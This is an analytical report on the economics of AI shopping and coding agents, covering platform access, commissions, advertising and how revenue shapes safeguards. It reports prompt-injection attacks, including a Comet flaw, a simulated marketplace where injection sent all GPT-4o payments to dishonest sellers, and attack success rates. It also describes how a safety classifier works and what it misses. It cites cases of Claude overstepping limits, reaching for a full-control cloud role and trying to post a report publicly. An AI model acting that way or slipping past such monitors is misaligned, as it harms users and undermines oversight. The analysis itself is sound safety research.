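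Constantin reports that Amazon's September complaint, like its block on Muse, relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that conflicts with evidence from its own servers. If the statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the conflict could undermine the factual basis for the August ruling.

If an agent needs only the customer's permission to shop on a site, any developer can build one that shops anywhere, and shops have to compete to be chosen. If the shop must also agree, Amazon can admit the agents it likes, charge others for access, or direct all customers to its own agent. Large developers could afford to negotiate with hundreds of shops, but a new one probably couldn't.

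### Rules on defaults and access

The US government's case against Google's search monopoly has led to limits on how Google distributes its Gemini assistant. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Assistant and the Gemini app. He also barred Google from making phone companies carry Gemini as a condition of getting its app store. That December he limited default agreements, including those for Gemini, to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

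Google may still pay for placement, as long as it doesn't pay for exclusivity. Samsung, for example, can take Google's money for Gemini and also install a rival's agent. In February 2026, Samsung announced that its new phones would also respond to "Hey Plex", which opens Perplexity. Yearly contracts let other developers bid for the default more often, but Google can fund its bids from advertising profits, while OpenAI was losing $10.9 billion a quarter on its adjusted measure.

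In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on very large platforms, to specify how Google should give other AI companies access to the Android features that Gemini uses. It planned to finish within six months. Such proceedings set out what a company must do, without finding that it has broken the law.

Equal access would be worth more to a developer such as OpenAI than another icon on the home screen, because its agent could respond to a spoken command, see what the customer is looking at and act across apps, as Gemini can. But Google reasonably argues that each extra company with deep access to a phone adds a security risk. Neither the Commission's work on Android nor Judge Mehta's order requires app companies to cooperate. In China, ByteDance had permission to access the phone, but app companies stopped it.

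### Whether a place on the screen earns money

The payments between Google and Apple suggest that placement is worth much less for AI than for search. Evidence in the search case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser. For Gemini in Siri, Apple reportedly pays Google about a twentieth of that amount. The search default sends Google people who click on advertisements, whereas answering Siri users' questions takes computing power and, at least under the reported arrangement, earns Google only a fee.

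The cost of running agents also limits what a platform's owner can give away. One job a week as large as the checkout fix would cost about $34 a year per user, or $34 billion a year for a billion users. Most errands are smaller than a software repair, but even at a tenth of the cost the total would be $3.4 billion a year. This helps explain why Google put Gemini's answers in Chrome for free but kept auto browse for subscribers.

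Platform owners have a clearer reason to add agents, which is to protect their existing businesses. If people start asking an agent for a hotel instead of searching for one, Google loses the chance to show them advertisements unless the agent is Google's. Microsoft wants people to stay in Windows and Office, and Apple wants them to keep buying iPhones. An agent that earns nothing directly can still be worth its cost if it prevents a small loss in a much larger business.

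Amazon's block fits this pattern, because agents could reduce its advertising revenue. TechSpot, citing Forbes, puts that revenue at $68 billion last year, about a tenth of Amazon's total. Anthropic would take in as much in a year at its third-quarter rate. Companies pay Amazon to put products in front of shoppers, but an agent that goes straight to the right cartridge doesn't look at those products the way a person does. If agents reduced Amazon's advertising revenue by 5%, it would lose $3.4 billion a year. Its security objections may be sincere, but it would have a financial reason to block Muse even without them.

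Developers that own no platform have done best in markets where they don't need one. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in a quarter, mainly from businesses, whose staff install its agents or connect to them through an API. A button in Chrome or a place in Siri would have added little to those sales. But an agent that runs errands for consumers has to use other companies' shops and apps, often through a competitor's browser or phone. OpenAI has more to lose here because half its revenue comes from consumers, and it wants to earn more from its over one billion users.

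Extensions and mobile apps are the cheapest way to reach those people, and Muse shows that they can work, at least for a company of Meta's size. But they leave the developer vulnerable to both the platform's owner and the shops. The alternative is to get the shops' consent. Bishop (2026) asks in *Amazon’s fight with Meta* whether the large platforms can agree on common rules, who would pay whom, and whether people even want an agent to shop for them. A shop that expects an agent to bring new customers may let it in for free, but one that already has the customers, as Amazon does, will want something in return.

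## Commissions and advertising as agent revenue

Advertising in ChatGPT began in February 2026 and had reached a run rate of $2 billion by the autumn. Commissions on the sales that agents make have earned very little. OpenAI gave up its first attempt after about six months and takes no cut of purchases under its second.

### How a purchase works

OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025. It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for orders and payments that OpenAI wrote with the payment company Stripe. Based on the description in OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), a customer who needed printer ink would have gone through these steps:

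1. The shop supplies product data, such as descriptions, prices and stock levels.
2. ChatGPT compares products with the customer's request and shows the closest matches. The customer taps "Buy" on one of them.
3. The customer confirms the order, the address and the card. ChatGPT receives a payment token, a code that stands in for the card and works only for that amount at that shop.
4. ChatGPT sends the order and the token to the shop, which accepts or declines the order, takes the payment and ships the ink.
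5. The shop pays OpenAI a fee on the completed sale.

The customer still chose the cartridge in step 2. A more independent agent would make that choice itself and might ask only for approval to pay.

OpenAI called its charge "a small fee" and didn't give a rate. The Information later reported that merchants using Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, would pay 4% on top of their usual card-processing costs.

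### Why Instant Checkout closed

EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* reports that by March 2026, OpenAI was sending buyers back to merchants' own apps, such as those of Instacart, Target, Expedia and Booking.com. OpenAI had announced that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon", but only about 12 went live. Claw Times cites an analyst at the research firm Forrester who puts the number at roughly 30.

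Customers also bought little through Instant Checkout. OpenAI found that people researched products in ChatGPT and then bought them elsewhere, according to TechRound. Instant Checkout handled only one item at a time, and a shop's own site already had the customer's address, past orders and loyalty points. The shortage of Shopify merchants can't fully explain the low sales, because Etsy's American sellers were available from the first day.

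OpenAI also never built a system to collect and pay state sales taxes. EcomCrew takes this as a sign that sales stayed tiny. The lack of a system could equally have kept merchants away, so it's weak evidence of how much people bought. OpenAI didn't publish sales figures.

The protocol continued after Instant Checkout ended. The Keyword explains that the protocol's design separates finding a product from paying for it, and that Instant Checkout was unusual in keeping both inside ChatGPT. OpenAI can still use shops' product data to recommend products, but it earns no commission if the customer then pays on the shop's site and the shop has not agreed to share revenue from the sale.

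### Google's protocols

The Agent Payments Protocol, one of Google's two standards, was announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. It has the customer sign a digital "mandate" before an agent pays, as proof of permission. A mandate can cover a particular basket or an instruction for later, such as buying a certain cartridge if its price falls below $30. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the bank and the shop can check what the customer allowed.

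The Universal Commerce Protocol, from January 2026, covers shopping from search to returns. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and soon let American shoppers buy from Etsy and Wayfair inside its AI search and the Gemini app. Stripe, which wrote the rival protocol with OpenAI, also endorsed it. Shops and payment companies have little reason to commit to one protocol while sales through agents are small.

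Google doesn't appear to have published sales volumes for either protocol. It needs a commission less than OpenAI does because shops already pay it for advertisements. A fee on each sale might also discourage shops from taking part.

### Paying by card without the shop's help

Instant Checkout required each merchant to sign up. In June 2026 OpenAI and Visa announced a way to avoid this requirement. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that agents could in principle pay at any of the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa. Customers would set spending caps and restrict where the agent could shop, while Visa would handle fraud detection and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

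The first consumer product, ChatGPT Wallet, arrived on November 13. It also works with American Express and Mastercard. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. For now, only American adults on the Pro plan can use the wallet, through OpenAI's dots agents.

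OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now. It might find one hard to collect, since a shop that only accepts a card has no agreement to pay OpenAI. The card networks could share their fees with OpenAI, but those fees are small and the customer's bank already takes most of them.

Sellers can still refuse agents, as Amazon does. Two days before Wallet's launch, United Airlines announced that it would block agents from booking tickets. Other sites block agents by accident because their fraud systems flag them as fraudulent. OpenAI has published instructions for letting its agents through and is working with four fraud-detection firms.

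### How large a purchase must be

At an illustrative fee of 2%, a purchase must reach $116 to cover an agent task costing $2.32, the API price of the checkout fix with 90% of its input cached. Buying ink should take fewer tokens than repairing software, but many shopping errands end without a sale, and the developer pays for those too.

| Cost of the task | Fee | Purchase needed if every task ends in a sale | If one task in five does |
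|---|---|---|---|
| $2.32 | 2% | $116 | $580 |
| $2.32 | 4% | $58 | $290 |
| $2.32 | 10% | $23.20 | $116 |
| $0.70 | 2% | $35 | $175 |
| $0.23 | 2% | $11.50 | $57.50 |

The $0.70 row is based on the assumption that serving the task costs the developer 30% of the API price. The last row is for a task a tenth as large, or a much cheaper model.

Developers can also cut the cost by changing how agents use a checkout page. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) describes Stripe's use of WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page offer an agent functions to call. An agent can then submit an address in one call instead of studying the page and filling in each box.

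Some trades can afford much higher commissions than others. Hotels commonly pay booking sites 15% or more, and a room costs far more than a cartridge. A supermarket that keeps a few cents of profit from each dollar of sales can't afford even 4%. Travel is therefore one of the best markets for commissions, so United's refusal costs developers more than a stationery shop's would.

Even a successful commission business would take time to add much to OpenAI's revenue. At a 2% fee, its agents would have to sell $5 billion of goods a quarter to earn $100 million, or 1% of the company's third-quarter revenue.

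### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. They appear below ChatGPT's answers with a label. The growth has been fast:

| When | Run rate of ChatGPT ads |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | $100 million |
| End of August | $1 billion |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion |

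The last two figures come from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) warns that the latest figure may reflect a holiday peak. The $2 billion figure is a safer guide, and equals 4% of the $50 billion total run rate OpenAI had reached by the end of September.

OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios (2026). If the first figure means revenue for the calendar year, OpenAI will miss it by a wide margin. Ad revenue at annual rates of $1 billion from February to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December would total only about $1.3 billion, and those rates considerably overstate the early months. The 2030 target looks even more ambitious, because the advertising group WPP Media expects the whole world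 market for ads in generative AI to reach $100 billion that year, and OpenAI would have to share it with at least Google.

ChatGPT's ads pay for chat more than for agents. About 1.1 billion of its weekly users don't pay, so $2 billion a year in ad revenue comes to less than $2 per free user. That is below the roughly $5 it cost to serve each free user in 2025, and it wouldn't cover one agent task a year at $2.32 per task.

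Ads can bring in far more per sale than a commission. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) cites an online shop that earned three dollars of sales for each dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. On a $100 sale, that shop paid OpenAI about $33, compared with $2 under a 2% commission. A shop with a 30% margin would lose money on that sale and would need repeat purchases to make up the loss. OpenAI chose the example, and several days earlier advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

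OpenAI chooses ads using the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, other information from their use of ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or aim for an outcome such as a sale, and their websites report back what people do. An advertiser that pays per sale is already close to paying a commission.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads and of product placements that users hadn't asked for. It made ChatGPT's ads the focus of its first Super Bowl campaign (杨, 2026, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*). The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay by the token. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing its policy and said it would explain why if it did. It also expressed interest in having Claude complete purchases for people, and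 a commission on those purchases could create much the same conflict of interest as an ad.

### When the seller pays the buyer's agent

Suppose one shop sells a cartridge for $30 and pays no commission, while another sells the same cartridge for $34 and pays 5%. The customer saves $4 at the first shop, but the agent's developer earns a commission, $1.70, only if the agent buys from the second. Even when every shop pays the same percentage, the developer earns more if the customer buys something more expensive.

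Estate agents and financial advisers have long had this conflict of interest, but an AI agent makes it harder to notice. Someone who sees an ad under an answer can ignore it, but when an agent compares 40 cartridges and presents one, few customers will go through the other 39. The agent could also learn to favour paying shops without anyone intending it, if the developer trains or adjusts it to increase revenue.

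Instant Checkout already had a small version of the problem. OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence results and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly on whether they had Instant Checkout enabled, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI's reason was that Instant Checkout made buying easier, which is true, but this also meant that joining a programme that charged fees could move a merchant up the list.

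### Experiments on what agents choose

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports the best-known experiment on how agents shop. The researchers built a mock online shop and asked agents to buy one product from a page of eight. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, then estimated how much each change affected the choice. The table converts one set of estimates from September 2025, based on nearly 4,000 choices, into the chance that the agent picks a product. If all eight were equally attractive, each would have a 12.5% chance.

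| Change to one product | Ordinary instructions | Told to ignore position and prioritise price |
|---|---|---|
| "Overall pick" badge | 56% | 16% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 10% | 10% |
| Price 10% higher | 11% | 7% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 20% | 14% |

The agent was slightly less likely to choose products marked as ads, but it trusted the shop's own badge far too much. A shop that sold such badges, or gave them to products with higher margins, could steer agents without appearing to advertise. Instructions to the agent made a large difference, which is encouraging for careful customers, but most people will name only the product they want.

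Position also mattered, but its effect varied. With the same instructions, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.4 in August and 1.9 in September. Telling the agent to ignore position only reduced the multiplier from 1.9 to 1.5. The researchers also found that small changes to a product's description, aimed at AI buyers, could win the seller a much larger market share.

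Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, released that November, simulated a market in which 100 customer agents searched for businesses such as restaurants, asked for offers and paid, while 300 business agents replied. The custom

's agents were strongly biased towards the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. A developer could therefore favour paying businesses just by passing on their offers first.

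The Microsoft team also had some businesses cheat by using fake credentials, false claims of popularity and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic, but prompt injection sent all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest sellers. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better. The agents' biases appeared even though their developers had no financial interest in which seller was chosen. A developer with such an interest would have less reason to fix biases that raised its income.

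### Whether labels and separation are enough

To address this conflict, OpenAI labels ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and bars advertisers from influencing what ChatGPT recommends. Newspapers and search engines have used similar rules for decades. The rules also serve OpenAI's long-term interest, since people who stop trusting ChatGPT's recommendations will stop asking for them, leaving advertisers with a smaller audience.

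Some evidence suggests that this can work. In the mock shop, a visible label made the agent a little less likely to choose a sponsored product, so an agent can at least take labels into account. OpenAI says its measures of trust stayed strong as ads spread to more countries, but it gave no numbers. People may also keep trusting recommendations that have changed without their knowledge.

In an experiment reported in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use chatbots, some of which worked product promotions into their answers. Participants struggled to notice the ads and tended to prefer the answers that hid them. OpenAI places ChatGPT's ads outside the answer, so the result doesn't count directly against the present design. It does suggest that customers would be poor at noticing if a developer started putting ads inside answers.

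Separation is also harder to maintain when an agent makes purchases. ChatGPT Wallet asks the customer to approve each purchase, so they can catch a wrong item or an inflated total. But a customer who approves a $34 cartridge may never learn about a $30 one. OpenAI expects people eventually to hand over purchases entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods, but a $40 spending limit would allow either cartridge.

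A developer could hide fees from the model that chooses products, and charge every shop the same flat fee per sale so that it earned no more from more expensive products. Outsiders could then test whether fees still affected the agent's choices by sending it the same shopping request many times, changing only which shop pays. The mock-shop researchers have already shown how to run such a test.

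## How revenue affects the safeguards built into agents

Sales have changed at least one important safeguard. In September 2026, Anthropic relaxed a rule it had called essential for catching attackers, after business customers said the rule made its best models hard to use. Other design choices are harder to interpret because commercial pressure is usually present, but there are often other good reasons for the same choice. For Claude Code's approval prompts, the design that sold better also seems to have been safer.

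### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard slows an agent down, so customers use it less and its developer loses $30 million a year in profit. The safeguard also cuts the expected harm from the agent from $100 million a year to $40 million. Society gains $30 million a year on balance, leaving aside what customers lose by using the agent less. But the developer weighs its lost profit against only the part of the prevented harm that it would have had to pay for.

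| Share of the harm the developer bears | What the safeguard saves it | Its overall gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | −$24 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $0 |
| 80% | $48 million | +$18 million |

A developer gains from adding a safeguard only if the share of the harm it bears is greater than the lost profit divided by the reduction in harm. If the lost profit is half the reduction in harm, the developer gains only if it bears more than half of the harm.

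In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says an agent's failures can hurt its developer through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. But other people bear much of the harm. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The company whose data leaked probably pays most of that, even if another company built the agent.

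The safeguard's net cost is lower if buyers will pay more for an agent they can trust. If the safeguard also brings in $25 million of profit from banks that wouldn't otherwise have bought the agent, its net cost falls to $5 million, and adding it benefits a developer that bears more than about 8% of the harm. If the banks bring in $40 million, the safeguard is profitable even if the developer bears none of the harm. The safeguard brings in this extra profit only if buyers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one.

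Some of the $30 million loss comes from customers who switch to a rival's faster agent. If every developer added the same safeguard, those customers would have no faster agent to switch to, and the loss might be only $10 million. The safeguard would then make financial sense if the developer bore at least a sixth of the harm.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a company made a choice for money, because these companies change their products almost every week. A developer's statement that sales were at stake is much better evidence, as is a change that follows customer complaints.

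### Approval prompts and automatic modes

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change and command. Anthropic calls this a safe default in *Auto mode for Claude Code* but concedes that users couldn't "kick off a large task and walk away". The approvals also cost money. If the checkout fix needs 40 approvals and each one takes a programmer 15 seconds, that's ten minutes of work. At $90 an hour, it costs $15, about seven times the $2.16 spent on tokens.

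Permission prompts only help if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they do seem to pay attention when a question is rarer and more important.

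Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

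Adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through, so together they would have stopped 89.6%. Testers working in someone else's code have less to lose than programmers working on their own, so the study probably understates how well human review works. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match auto mode.

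Auto mode has two layers. One scans the web pages, files and other material the agent reads, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other is a classifier that checks risky actions before they happen. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't affect the decision. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

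At its first release, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic admitted that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving each action carefully.

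Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. By then it had improved auto mode's classifier. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI-safety company, the share of invented attack cases that got past the classifier fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

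Many users had stopped reviewing each action their agents took. In June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. In a study published in February, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

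Anthropic advertises the commercial benefit of auto mode, which is good evidence that sales were one reason for it. The company says that business users who adopted the mode complete about 25% more pull requests, and that it makes it practical to leave Opus 5 working for hours. The 25% figure may overstate the benefit, since productive programmers are more likely to adopt such a feature. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, the company also found serious harm that nobody had requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has a similar weakness, because people chose which mode to use and the two groups may have been doing different work.

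A wish to sell more tokens explains the decision less well. Anthropic changed the default first for flat-fee subscribers, whose extra use costs the company money until they reach a limit, and it stopped charging them for the classifier's tokens. Customers who pay by the token had to opt in at first. Anthropic said this would give their administrators time to review the change.

Compared with prompts that people click through, auto mode reduces both harm and delay, so a developer would want it even if all the harm fell on others. Anthropic's incentives may be worse when it decides which safeguard to add next. Always requiring a person to approve the few irreversible actions might catch more mistakes than either system does now, because people refuse a larger share of prompts when they see fewer, but it would also stop an overnight job until morning.

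### Releasing browser agents with a known weakness

All the main developers of browser agents knew about prompt injection when they released their agents. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet. Comet didn't properly separate a web page's text from the user's request, so instructions hidden in a page could make the agent act in the user's other accounts. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave to fix the flaw, but Brave retested Comet and found the fix incomplete.

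When Anthropic began testing Claude in Chrome that month, it published results showing that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. By November it had reduced the rate to about 1% with a newer model, but warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. It opened the extension to all paying subscribers in December.

OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025. The next day the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. In December OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

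| Date | Agent or model | Attacks that succeeded | Who ran or commissioned the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in Chrome, with safeguards | 11.2% | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Claude in Chrome, newer model | about 1% | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, all permissions granted | 19.03% | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic |
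| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | OpenAI |

The tests used different attacks, so only the July results are comparable with each other. The last figure comes from Cross, who reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% for resisting instructions hidden in outside content. It scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions. The lower score matters more for an agent that mostly reads web pages.

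If attacks succeed independently at a rate of 2.87%, an agent that meets 24 of them has about an even chance of following at least one. Most users will meet few hostile pages, but an attacker who plants instructions on a popular site can reach thousands of agents at once.

Trajectory Labs' July results cover 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.4%. The testers used their own connection to the browser, so they didn't measure the extra safeguards in Anthropic's or OpenAI's Chrome extension. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its automatic review, which could change the result. Anthropic paid for the test, but the choice of attacks didn't obviously favour Claude, since the testers had developed them against an older Claude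 model.

It's unclear whether competition made developers release these agents sooner than they otherwise would have. Perplexity made Comet free in October 2025, the same month that OpenAI released Atlas. The timing is consistent with a race for users, but it could also be a coincidence. No published document shows that either company moved a date or dropped a safeguard because of the other. The companies explained their releases differently, arguing that if prompt injection can never be fully solved, waiting for a solution would mean never releasing a browser agent. Anthropic also argued that it needed real users to discover attacks that its own tests had missed.

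Anthropic's release is slightly better evidence of caution, because the company started with 1,000 subscribers and admitted more as the measured risk fell. But Anthropic had no browser of its own to promote, so it also had less to lose by going slowly.

Competition has helped to expose weak safeguards. Brave had a commercial reason to look for flaws in Comet, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to pay for a test that made Codex look worse than Claude Code. Both companies gave customers useful information. Developers therefore now use security as a selling point, at least when they can express it as a single percentage.

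### What agents can reach by default

Limiting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says auto mode blocked both actions. If the agent had lacked permission to grant such a role or post to outside sites, Anthropic would not have needed a classifier to stop it.

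Broad access is dangerous even when the user does nothing wrong. Cross describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract company data without the user doing anything. Copilot was valuable because it could read a worker's emails and documents, and the same access made the flaw serious.

Auto mode's defaults are a compromise. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check by the classifier. Auto mode trusts only the current code repository, so it treats sending data anywhere else as a possible leak. It also ignores users' own rules if they are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The classifier is designed never to approve leaking secrets, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

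A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, gives stronger protection. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who find a strict default annoying may turn it off. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping all the checks.

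Browser agents have the same problem. Claude in Chrome initially blocked financial sites, and in December 2025 OpenAI advised people to run Atlas's agent signed out of their accounts unless a task required signing in. A signed-out agent can compare the prices of ink cartridges, but it can't reorder the ones the customer bought last time. Such limits are enough to explain why even developers who care a great deal about safety want broad access. They don't show that any particular default was set for the sake of revenue.

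Developers may have a commercial motive for giving agents memory, because an agent that remembers a customer's projects needs fewer instructions and is harder to replace. But memory also collects private material in one place, and an instruction saved there by a hostile page can affect later jobs. If those records leaked, the developer would bear little of the harm to the customer's clients. The commercial motive remains a guess, because no developer has published a comparison of how much its default memory setting adds to sales and to risk.

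### Storing customers' data to catch misuse

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable models is the best evidence that sales can change a safeguard. Many large companies have zero data retention agreements, under which a developer deletes their prompts and the model's answers right after processing them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* said the company would keep the data for 30 days, even when customers bought the models through a cloud company.

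Anthropic's reason for storing conversations was that an attacker can spread an operation over many requests that each look harmless. A monitor that deletes each request after examining it can't connect them. The company promised that its staff couldn't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could see a conversation if, for example, automated systems had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they did. Anthropic also said it never trains on business customers' data without their explicit permission.

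In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its data-logging policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still considered the policy essential. Developers rarely state the commercial cost of a safeguard so plainly, and Anthropic had accepted that cost for more than two months.

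Customers in regulated industries objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing their data would break privacy rules, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use. Trusting Anthropic's reviewers doesn't solve the problem for a law firm that has promised its clients not to share their documents. These customers could keep using Anthropic's earlier models without retention, so Anthropic mainly risked losing the extra revenue from its best models rather than losing the customers altogether.

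OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some rival developers' data retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations. On August 19, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across requests while the data stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the conversation.

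Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring sends warnings to customers, and their own staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

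Anthropic says it made this change because large customers objected, which is a better explanation than OpenAI's offer. The offer probably didn't cause the change by itself. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and news of it leaked in the same week as OpenAI's preview. Work on that scale must have started earlier.

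Anthropic presents the new system as a technical solution that offers both privacy and safety, and that may prove right. But until the system was ready, the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. For those customers, it gave up the 30 days of stored data that it had recently called essential. The only apparent reason is that customers wanted the models immediately.

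The extra risk may have been small, because a regulated bank is much less likely than an anonymous customer to attack someone. But Anthropic had also cited stolen business credentials as a reason for storing data, and a thief can steal a bank's credentials too.

The new system also has a weakness that the old rule lacked. Sending warnings to the customer works well against a thief, whom the customer wants to stop, but less well if the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse. One attacker using several companies may also be harder to notice if each company's records stay in its own account. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement says how many attacks its new system detects compared with ordinary retention.

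Data retention remains the default for customers without a special agreement. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that Fable 5.1 requires 30 days of storage unless Anthropic has expressly authorised otherwise. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. Neither company's new system covers people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic was already storing. The companies redesigned a safeguard around the needs of the customers with the most money to spend, and individuals had no comparable influence.

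### What developers disclose

Buyers can't pay extra for a safe agent unless they know which agents are safe, and in 2025 most developers told them very little. The AI Agent Index, a survey of public documents that Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covered 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside tests for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

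Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute for tests of the whole agent. Claude may refuse a dangerous request in a chat, but the permissions and checks that the harness adds partly determine whether it deletes the wrong database. A company that builds an agent on Claude can weaken those checks and still cite Anthropic's tests as evidence of safety.

The index shows which documents were missing but not why. Some developers may have run tests but withheld the results because publishing a 5% failure rate would help a rival that had published nothing. Small companies may not have run any. Either way, a developer that spends money on a safeguard no buyer can see gets no extra sales from it. The four agents with published evaluations all came from frontier developers, which had already made public promises about testing their models, so it is hard to tell whether they published because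 of those promises or because customers demanded it.

### How often agents cheat

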